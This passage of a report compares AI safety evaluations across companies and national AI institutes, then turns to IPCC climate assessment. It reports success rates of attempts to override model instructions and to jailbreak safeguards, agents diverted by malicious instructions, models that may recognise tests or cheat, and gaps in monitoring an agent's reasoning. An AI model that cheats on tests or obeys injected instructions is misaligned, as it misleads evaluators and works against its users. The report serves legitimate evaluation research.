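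Companies still test their rivals' models, often without this kind of cooperation. For Astra's launch, OpenAI ran its own and Anthropic's models through a generic harness on computer tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. OpenAI chose the tasks, and outsiders can't rerun the benchmark because it is internal. OpenAI also had to leave Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. For ExploitGym, it substituted Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. An agreement like the one in 2025 could solve the refusal problem, because the developer can switch off safeguards for the tester.

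### Reporting standards and outside access

Better reporting would let readers judge which scores they can compare. STREAM, a voluntary standard that researchers proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, covers company reports on chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain how each test relates to a threat, how they built and scored the test, how they elicited the model's best performance, and how people performed on the same test. The standard includes a template for the results.

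The biology section of Astra's system card already contains much of this. For the virology test, OpenAI gives the number of questions, the scoring rule, the number of human experts and the effect of refusals. It is vaguer about elicitation. In a general statement, it says that it tried several methods, including different prompts and supporting software, and that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do. A reader can't tell from this whether another company tried harder with its own model.

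The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, works on shared methods within the industry. It publishes reports on how developers assess capabilities and set thresholds. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This may help them agree on common tests, but outsiders can't check a score using information that only the companies can see. AISI set out its own view of technical best practice on 12 October 2026 and plans to develop it with industry and others.

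Embedded evaluators would go further. They are outsiders who work within a company while it develops a model, with access to its systems, records and staff. AISI's tests of Astra show why they are needed, because AISI had little time and couldn't finish testing how well people can monitor the model when it works as an agent. In long hacking simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. SecureBio had better access, including a version of Astra that OpenAI had not trained to refuse biological requests. But access doesn't guarantee independence, because an embedded evaluator might still need the company's approval to publish, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

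### Why companies withhold details

Companies most often cite security as their reason for withholding details, and part of that argument is hard to dispute. Astra found flaws in software that people still use, so OpenAI withheld product names, configurations and how the exploits worked. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* omits technical details for the same reason. Once the software's maker has fixed a flaw and users have updated, this reason no longer applies, and the company could publish the details. Security also doesn't justify hiding test conditions. OpenAI disclosed the hours, the number of assistants and the level of human involvement in its browser test without helping attackers.

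In biology the danger lasts longer, because the human body can't be patched like software. A detailed question about making a virus more dangerous may remain hazardous for decades. Developers can still publish the number of questions, the scoring rule and the human baseline, and let vetted evaluators see the rest.

Companies also keep questions private to prevent contamination, but an independent organisation can hold them instead. The software company Zapier has a private set of 657 office tasks that Artificial Analysis uses to test models from competing developers. This keeps the questions secret without making a developer the only one to run the test.

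The commercial argument for withholding details is that they would help competitors. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's raw reasoning from users. Rivals could train on that text, but evaluators need it to check whether a model recognised a test or cheated, and a company can give it to them under a confidentiality agreement. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding token limits, numbers of attempts and harness settings, which reveal little about how a company trains its models but can change a score by tens of points.

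## Comparing results across countries: joint tests by national AI institutes

National AI institutes don't sell models, so they have less reason than developers to favour one in a comparison. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after the UK and US institutes dropped "safety" from their own names in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that members have refocused on the science behind evaluation. The new name reflects the narrower task of measuring AI, which countries can work on together even if they disagree about how strictly to regulate it.

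The Network has published three joint tests. In the first, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on benchmarks of school mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages. The pilot report from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, acknowledges that the first two benchmarks were probably saturated, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together. One lesson was that minor differences in method can affect results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

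### The same prompts in ten languages

Singapore led the second test, which compared models' safeguards across languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes took 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to bypass safeguards. They translated all or some of these into nine other languages and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm. Human annotators then labelled the same answers, and the human labels determined the scores.

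On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which model was which. Scores in other languages were usually a little lower than in English, with gaps of up to about 15 points. The exception was privacy, where the highest-scoring language other than English scored about 8 points higher than English for one model and 14 points higher for the other.

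In four languages, the judge disagreed with the annotators on no more than 5% of labels, but the figure was 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Japan's institute published a breakdown for 400 of the Japanese prompts. Considering only whether an answer was acceptable, it shows:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
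| Unacceptable answers the judge missed | 40 (49%) | 19 (63%) |
| Agreement between judge and people | 90.0% | 95.3% |

The judge never marked an acceptable answer as unacceptable, but it missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the second's. Agreement was still higher for the second model because that model gave fewer unacceptable answers. A government that relied on the judge alone would have estimated the first model's failure rate at 10% instead of 20%.

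Most often, the judge gave too much weight to a warning. In one case, a model explained how to run a DNA test on a named person's hair and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer, but the human annotator did not. The Japanese team also notes that annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. This may have influenced their labels, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

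### What translation changes

More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the models gave different answers. In the rest, annotators judged similar answers differently. When a prompt asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, for example, the French annotator considered the answer detailed enough to act on and the English annotator did not. Even annotators working in the same language sometimes disagreed, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

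Translation can also change the request. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word meaning "copy". Local law can make a harmful request harmless. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which came out of copyright in Canada at the start of 2016. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, so it considered the prompt invalid as a test of copyright violation.

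Weak language skills can make a model look safe. Some Telugu answers were so hard to read that an annotator could mark them safe, although the model had not refused. In one dataset, certain models gave 62% of their answers to Japanese prompts in English. A single safety score for each language would combine these language failures with failures of the safeguards.

Japan and Australia also ran the test themselves in Japanese and Mandarin, with nearly the same settings as Singapore. In Japan's results, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. On a much smaller set of prompts about private and sensitive information, the first model scored 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of about one answer.

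### Testing agents

The third test covered agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 fraud and leakage tasks in each of nine languages.

According to human annotators, one model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The other passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. With 156 tasks, a 46% pass rate has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 8 points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Each model also attempted each task only once per language.

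Agents passed if they refused harmful requests, but refusing a harmless request counted as a failure. On some tasks, an agent also failed if it could not use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures, so the low pass rates partly reflect poor ability. France's institute tried a version of the scoring instructions that recorded tool failures separately, which would help distinguish unsafe agents from incompetent ones.

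Two language models judged the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. These rates are higher than in the second test, probably in part because agents' actions are harder to judge. The organisers had also stopped showing the judges' verdicts on the main annotation sheet, which may have exposed disagreements that were hidden before. Both judges were generally more lenient than the annotators but stricter in Mandarin, so no single correction would work for every language.

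For the hacking part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on the 40 puzzles in Cybench and 79 from another benchmark, InterCode. They changed one setting at a time to see how much each affected the scores. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Adding instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, but one model did worse when its output was more random. That model also used up its token limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped.

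Institutes may still need to account for such settings, because stronger models may make better use of extra computing time, as AISI's later findings indicate. The number of attempts matters too. Over ten attempts, the two models had mixed results on 39 and 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, respectively, so counting any success as a pass would give a much higher score than averaging across attempts.

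### One test, built twice

Korea's and Singapore's institutes ran a more direct comparison, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They designed 12 everyday tasks in which an agent could leak sensitive information without being attacked. In one, the agent emails a supplier a meeting summary and must leave out that its own company is considering suing the supplier.

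Both institutes gave all 12 tasks to the same three agents, ten times each, and used the same judge and scoring criteria. But each built its own software, with different tools, a different way for the agent to talk to a simulated user, and a different limit on the length of a run. The table shows how many runs out of 60 were fully correct and fully safe:

| Tasks | Agent | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
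|---|---|---|---|
| Six written by Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
| | B | 35 | 21 |
| | C | 14 | 16 |
| Six written by Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
| | B | 20 | 19 |
| | C | 10 | 11 |

Baek and colleagues excluded 17 unfinished runs from Singapore's percentages. In the table, those runs count as failures, which brings the two institutes' results on Korea's tasks very close together.

Five of the six pairs differ by two runs or fewer. The sixth, agent B on Singapore's tasks, differs by 23 percentage points, or about 2.6 standard errors, so the gap probably isn't due to chance. The institutes disagreed about how often agent B completed the task correctly, but they agreed about safety. It was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's.

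The totals also hide some differences. On Korea's tasks, agent C met 89.7% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's software but only 74.2% in Korea's, and fell from second place to last. Some of that gap is because the 89.7% figure leaves out eight unfinished runs.

An agent that fails early can also avoid leaking information, because it can't leak anything in an email it never sends. On Singapore's tasks, such failures made 12.8% of the safety criteria inapplicable for agent A in Korea's software, but only 2.1% in Singapore's software. Baek and colleagues therefore report these cases alongside the safety scores.

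The judge agreed with people on 99.3% of the criteria in a sample of Singapore's runs and 95.6% in a sample of Korea's. Agreement was much higher than in the third joint test, and the wording of the criteria probably helped. Where possible, the institutes asked about facts, such as whether an email contained an access key, instead of whether the agent had behaved safely. Agreement on whole runs in Singapore's sample was lower, at 91.7%, because each run had about 11 criteria and a disagreement on any one of them counted as a disagreement on the run.

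After the second joint test, Singapore's institute recommended that countries use common testing software. Common software makes scores easier to compare, but any fault in it affects every country's results. If Korea had used Singapore's software, neither institute would have seen how much agent B's lead depended on the software. A separately built test is therefore a better check on an important finding, though common software is useful for routine comparisons.

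### What the members agree on

Members of the Network agree that evaluators should state their objective before they begin, describe each test in enough detail for others to repeat it, and report each test separately. Evaluators should also check their results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should suit elicitation to the purpose of the test, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures when testing.

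The UK AI Security Institute also reports that members and companies have not settled whether evaluations should use risk models, what evaluators should prioritise, or how much they should publish about worrying capabilities. They disagree about how flexible report templates should be, and have no settled method for testing complete AI systems instead of models alone. Two institutes could follow all the agreed principles and still use different benchmarks, harnesses and thresholds.

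Their legal roles differ too. The EU's AI Office supervises companies under the AI Act, so it needs measures that can withstand a legal challenge. AISI is not a regulator, so it can replace a test as soon as the test stops being useful.

Formal standards specify some of the details. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 specification from two international standards bodies, covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort items into classes. One common measure is recall, the share of relevant cases that a system finds. In the Japanese data above, the judge's recall for unacceptable answers was 51% for the first model and 37% for the second. Reporting recall as well as agreement would show how much a judge misses. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations covers choosing and running a benchmark and reporting the results, but it does not specify what score would indicate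 danger.

Shared code can standardise a test more completely than a written document can. In the third joint test, the UK, the EU and Australia used CAISI's version of Cybench, although the US did not take part.

The institutes published the prompts from their second test, so anyone can repeat it. When an institute has to keep its questions secret, as in biology, other countries can't check the test and have to trust the score.

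### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Members have unequal roles in the joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) compared the documented roles of all ten members and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya labelled the Kiswahili answers in the second test and wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own methods. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests.

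The same is true of Canada, so national income doesn't fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that both countries may have chosen their roles, and that published reports may leave out some of the work.

The division of work can affect the quality of the results. The judges in the third test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the Network, and Kenya had little control over the judges. People who know a language well are the most likely to notice judging errors, but they can't correct them without some control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one part of a test, including its measures and scoring, and have direct access to the models. Institutes with few staff and little computing power would need more of both to do this.

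### Access to new models

Anyone could download most of the models in the joint tests. To influence a model's release, an institute needs access beforehand. The US and UK institutes had such access to OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and shared their findings with the company before the release. According to NIST, they ran "separate but complementary tests". This let them test more in the limited time, but it was a weaker check on each other's results than running the same tests would have been.

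In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities considered them secure. Anthropic then stopped AISI from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed its position. Trump's spokespeople and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

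The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI could again test leading models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

Even a short interruption can leave a gap in a series of comparisons. An institute may be able to test the missing model later, but by then its findings can't influence the decision to release the model. An assessment body that relied on AISI's results would also have to consider whether AISI chose not to test a model or was unable to.

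### Measuring a rival's models

China is not a member of the Network, but Chinese researchers publish their own evaluations of frontier risks. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported tests of Chinese and US models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and self-replication. It placed models in green, yellow or red zones. It recommended stronger safeguards for models in the yellow zone, and suspending development or deployment of any in the red zone.

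No model reached a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry. These zones serve much the same purpose as US companies' capability thresholds.

Two months later, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It compared three DeepSeek models with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents based on the US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI's announcement quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and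 shortsighted".

Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, replied that the report was political and offered no evidence of backdoors or stolen data. Weak safeguards are a problem even without a backdoor, so his reply doesn't contradict CAISI's figures. His objection that the report was political is stronger against another CAISI test, which counted how often models repeated what CAISI considered misleading Chinese government narratives. A fair comparison of political bias would also have to test the models on the US government's narratives.

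DeepSeek had published its own safety results in *Nature* earlier that September. It rated its R1 model as roughly comparable to GPT-4o in safety without the additional controls in DeepSeek's online service, and as safer with them. Because the model's weights are public, people can also run it without those controls. Tests of the weights and of the online service therefore measure different things, and a comparison with a US company's online service needs to specify which version of R1 was tested.

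A Chinese institute could repeat CAISI's tests of DeepSeek on its own computers. To repeat the tests of the American models used for comparison, it would need access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, which neither company offers in China.

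## How the IPCC combines evidence on climate

The IPCC relies on published research, so it doesn't need access to anyone's laboratory. Hundreds of scientists write its reports, and the governments of its 195 member states approve the main conclusions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) is one of several proposals to apply this process to AI.

The United Nations established the IPCC in 1988. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and how people can adapt, and ways to limit it. Each group publishes a report every five to seven years, and a shorter synthesis report combines their findings. The working groups' sixth reports came out in 2021 and 2022, and authors are now writing the seventh.

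### One assessment cycle

A cycle begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline of each report. According to the IPCC, more than 100 experts from 51 countries met for four days in Oslo in 2009 to outline one special report. Governments then decide whether to commission each report, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Some governments use this stage to keep topics out. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that they have opposed terms as basic as "fossil fuel".

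Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, who work unpaid. The elected scientists who lead each working group choose among the nominees, and can also choose people nobody nominated. They have to aim for a range of scientific views, regions and experience, and a balance of men and women. In August 2025, the IPCC appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries for its seventh assessment (IPCC, 2026).

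Expert reviewers normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then review a revised draft, and governments comment once more on the final draft of the summary. Each chapter also has two to four review editors. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), their job is to ensure that authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

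Finally, government delegates meet, usually for a week, to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The authors sit on a podium and answer requests for changes. If a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, they meet the authors informally at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many delegations are unhappy, they form a group co-chaired by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that also fails, the delegates can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

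### Who may change what

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments have more control over the summaries than over the chapters:

| Text | Who drafts it | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters of a working group's report | Chapter authors | Accept them without discussing each line |
| A working group's Summary for Policymakers | The group's co-chairs, with authors | Approve every line |
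| Main text of the synthesis report | A team led by the IPCC chair | Adopt it section by section |
| Summary of the synthesis report | The same team | Approve every line |

Once a working group has approved its summary, the full Panel of governments can note disagreements but can't change the text. The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, and authors have to be consulted to make sure it is. De Pryck writes that the IPCC would generally face severe criticism if it accepted a change without the authors' consent.

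An accepted chapter can also be changed to match the approved summary, but otherwise only to correct minor errors. In the sixth assessment, for example, a figure in the first chapter quoted a finding about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. A list of corrections from the IPCC replaced the quotation with the approved wording, which kept the same numbers but gave a separate confidence level for each end of the range.

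### Confidence and likelihood

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's confidence language. Authors grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also grade agreement as low, medium or high. From these two grades, they judge their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high.

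No fixed rule converts the grades to a confidence level, although more evidence and more agreement should raise it. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only the two grades. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean an 80% or 90% chance of being right.

For probabilities, authors use a separate likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
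| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood scale describes how probable an outcome is, and the confidence scale describes how sure authors are of a finding. For example, a statistician can say with very high confidence that someone who buys one lottery ticket is exceptionally unlikely to win. Authors who have no idea whether something will happen should not call it "about as likely as not", because that term implies that they know the odds. When they state a likelihood without a confidence level, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high.

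Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before discussion starts. Authors must explain in the chapter how they graded the evidence, so that readers can trace a finding back to its sources.

Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC has not updated its uncertainty framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence levels often rest on expert judgement instead of a process others could repeat. The fixed vocabulary makes it clear what a team concluded, but another team could read the same studies and reasonably choose a different level.

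### Three ways to estimate climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-term warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, leaving out the slow effects of changing ice sheets. Nobody can measure it directly, so for the sixth assessment, *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues) estimated it from several lines of evidence.

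The first is the physics of individual processes, such as how clouds change as the air warms. Doubling carbon dioxide traps an extra 3.93 watts per square metre. For each degree of warming, the planet sends about 1.16 more watts per square metre back to space. Warming stops when the two balance:

sensitivity = 3.93 / 1.16 ≈ 3.4°C

The 1.16 has a standard deviation of 0.40. The sensitivity is 2.5°C if the true value is one standard deviation higher, at 1.56, and 5.2°C if it is one standard deviation lower, at 0.76. An error of the same size can therefore lower the result by 0.9°C or raise it by 1.8°C, which is why high values are hard to exclude. Including the uncertainty in the 3.93, Forster and colleagues got a likely range of 2.5 to 5.1°C and a very likely range of 2.1 to 7.7°C.

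The second line of evidence is the instrumental record. Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019, the world warmed by 1.03°C. Greenhouse gases and other influences added 2.20 watts per square metre, of which 0.59 was still heating the planet, mainly the oceans, instead of returning to space. This gives:

sensitivity = 3.93 × 1.03 / (2.20 − 0.59) ≈ 2.5°C

This estimate is probably too low. So far, warming has been relatively strong in regions where it sends a lot of extra energy to space, and scientists expect that pattern to change. One way of allowing for the change raises the estimate to 3.5°C, with a range of 1.7 to 13.8°C. The instrumental record therefore provides strong evidence against low values (sensitivity is extremely likely to be above 1.6°C) but does little to constrain the upper end.

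The third line of evidence comes from past climates, such as the last ice age. The influences on climate then were large and changed slowly, so the planet had time to come close to balance. This avoids the main weakness of the instrumental record. But researchers have to infer ancient temperatures from indirect evidence and separate out the effects of ice sheets, and the climate may have responded differently then than it does now.

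Forster and colleagues also considered how sensitivity relates, across climate models, to things scientists can observe. Their best estimate from all the evidence was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The likely range is 1.5°C wide, compared with 2.6°C for the process studies alone.

### Why independence mattered

The fifth assessment did not explicitly combine the lines of evidence. Combining them narrows the range because a value has to be compatible with all of them, but this works only if they don't share errors.

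Suppose three studies each get a result that is three times as probable if climate sensitivity is 3°C as if it is 5°C. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply, and together the studies favour 3°C by a factor of 27. Someone who first considered the two values equally probable would now give 5°C a probability of 1 in 28, or about 4%. If all three relied on the same data and methods, they would count as one study, so the factor would stay at 3 and the probability of 5°C would be 25%.

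Forster and colleagues describe the evidence from past climates as "largely independent" of the other two lines. The word "largely" is needed because the figure 3.93 appears in both calculations above, and researchers also use climate models to estimate some of the inputs to the instrumental calculation.

Dependence between quantities can also make a range narrower. In climate models, the energy trapped by carbon dioxide and the planet's response to warming tend to vary together so that their effects partly cancel. Allowing for this would have narrowed the process-based range by 14%. Forster and colleagues had low confidence that the real climate behaves this way, so they treated the two quantities as independent and kept the wider range.

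In *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, Cooke and Wielicki (2018) warn that simple rules for combining different kinds of evidence can easily mislead. An explicit calculation at least lets other scientists change one part and see how the result changes. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* did this with new evidence about the last ice age. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* used Bayes' rule to update the estimate for one effect of clouds and left all the other evidence unchanged.

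### Running the same experiments on many models

Much of the evidence about future warming comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups run the same experiments on their own climate models and share the output. In one experiment, carbon dioxide quadruples instantly, and in another it rises by 1% a year and doubles after 70 years. Because every model is given the same conditions, most of the differences in long-term warming come from the models themselves.

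In the project's sixth round, the models disagreed more about climate sensitivity than in the fifth, and some gave values above 5°C. The IPCC still narrowed its assessed range, because it used other evidence rather than simply averaging the models. Some of the most sensitive models matched recent warming and past climates less well, and some of the least sensitive also had trouble with past climates. The IPCC's chart of the evidence on climate sensitivity shows the models' own values only for comparison. Running the same experiments revealed how much the models disagreed, but scientists needed outside evidence to judge which results were plausible.

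The shared output also lets researchers test their methods on a simulated planet whose true sensitivity they know. They applied the instrumental calculation to one model's simulation of recent history and got 1.8°C, although that model's actual sensitivity was 5.0°C. For another model, the figures were 4.1°C and 5.5°C. Such tests are partly why Forster and colleagues concluded that the historical record gives values that are too low.

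Researchers also have to choose which future emissions the models assume. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, stresses that the IPCC assesses published scenarios and has none of its own. According to PINA, a Pacific news service, he said the main scenarios in the project's seventh round will cover a narrower range of emissions than those in the sixth.

### A policy choice inside a metric

Governments often combine different greenhouse gases into a single total, which requires an exchange rate between them. The usual one is global warming potential:

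global warming potential = energy trapped over a chosen period by 1 kg of a gas / energy trapped over the same period by 1 kg of carbon dioxide

The result depends heavily on the period. Methane traps far more energy than carbon dioxide but lasts only about 12 years on average, so roughly 80% of its direct effect comes in the first 20 years. Much of the carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century. Methane's global warming potential is therefore about 80 over 20 years and a little under 30 over 100 years.

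Suppose a company can prevent a tonne of methane from leaking, but only by emitting an extra 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, the methane is equivalent to about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so preventing the leak has a net benefit of about 30 tonnes. Over 100 years, the methane is equivalent to less than 30 tonnes, so preventing the leak has a net harm of more than 20. Scientists can agree on every measurement and still not know whether the company should go ahead, because that depends on how much it matters to limit warming in the next few decades rather than later.

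The choice of metric also affects what countries mean by "net zero". Forster and colleagues conclude that if the world reached net zero for all greenhouse gases, measured by their warming effect over 100 years, temperatures would typically peak and then fall. Net zero for carbon dioxide, along with a declining effect from the other gases, would generally be enough to stop further warming. A single 100-year total is simple, but two plans with the same total rarely produce the same temperature, because the gases act at different speeds. Newer metrics, or separate totals for short-lived and long-lived gases, predict temperature better.

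### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's best-known mistake was in its fourth assessment, published in 2007. A chapter on Asia claimed that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The claim was badly wrong, and it came from a report by the campaign group WWF instead of peer-reviewed research. Reviewers had questioned it, but it stayed in the chapter, and the IPCC acknowledged the error only in January 2010.

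The IPCC then invited the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review its procedures. Hicks and Ward note that the review appeared on 31 August 2010 and that a number of improvements followed. The guidance on confidence language addressed some of the review's recommendations. At a meeting in Kampala, the IPCC (2011) also revised its rules for preparing reports. The current rules include a protocol for investigating and correcting errors, and set conditions for using sources that have not been peer-reviewed.

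These changes address the causes of the glacier error more directly than extra government scrutiny would have. The error was in a chapter, and governments accept chapters without going through each line. To prevent it, authors needed to check the original source, and review editors needed to make sure that authors answered objections.

### Whether the reports understate risk

Critics also accuse the IPCC of making climate change sound less dangerous than it is. A conclusion that everyone can accept may be weaker than the one the evidence supports, and governments can add vague terms and caveats. De Pryck cites studies which documented that, in the IPCC's early years, Saudi Arabia and the United States tried to emphasise uncertainty in order to delay action.

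In the IPCC's written guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report on improbable outcomes with severe consequences, and to include their probabilities where possible. In the headline statements of its 2021 *Climate Change* report, the IPCC said that ice-sheet collapse and abrupt changes in ocean circulation could not be ruled out and belonged in any risk assessment.

The likely range for climate sensitivity is 2.5 to 4°C. The very likely range extends to 5°C, though Forster and colleagues had only medium confidence in that upper limit. If the 10% probability outside the very likely range is split evenly between the two ends, there is a 1 in 20 chance that sensitivity is above 5°C. The reports include this information, but a planner who reads only the likely range will miss it. Understatement is therefore a more serious problem in the summaries and the way people use them than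 in the chapters. The IPCC has also erred in the other direction, as in the glacier error, which overstated a danger.

### Political pressure at approval

The dispute over political influence is more intense when a finding affects international negotiations. During the fifth assessment, governments clashed over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income levels, and over a paragraph about how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Several governments did not want either in the summary while they were negotiating the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that policymakers were now writing a summary meant to inform them.

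Authors can resist changes that governments want. De Pryck recounts a case described by the philosopher John Broome, an author of the same assessment, in which governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The governments became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

Defenders of approval say it gives governments a stake in the conclusions and makes them harder to dispute in later negotiations. De Pryck finds that most government comments make the summary clearer. But approval doesn't bind anyone to act. The United States approved the summary of a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, then stated for the record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Researchers have suggested drawing more attention to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments don't rewrite line by line, and assessing the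 most contested political questions outside the IPCC.

### Slow reports and the current deadlock

Reports that appear every five to seven years can miss important developments. The most recent working group reports came out before 2024, the first year in which global temperatures averaged more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Formal reviews explain only part of the delay. The rules require at least 14 weeks of review, six by experts and eight by experts and governments together. The first report of the seventh assessment is due about 33 months after its authors were appointed, and most of that time goes to writing, revising and meeting.

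Governments have also failed to agree on a schedule for the seventh assessment, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026, their sixth failure in a row (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Many countries want all three working group reports in time for November 2028, when governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options that emerged from the talks. Under all four, the first report would be finished by May 2028, but the last would arrive between September 2028 and July 2029, depending on the option.

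Countries including Saudi Arabia, India and Russia supported publishing the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). They argue that a rushed schedule would overload reviewers and compromise the IPCC's independence. Supporters of the earlier dates suspect oil producers of stalling. In the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, says a very fast process would exclude people. Scientists from poorer countries may struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. But the group of least developed countries warned that delay would keep the latest science out of the 2028 review.

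Both concerns are legitimate. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that governments on each side cited the need to include developing countries. Zambia proposed keeping the earlier dates while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support.

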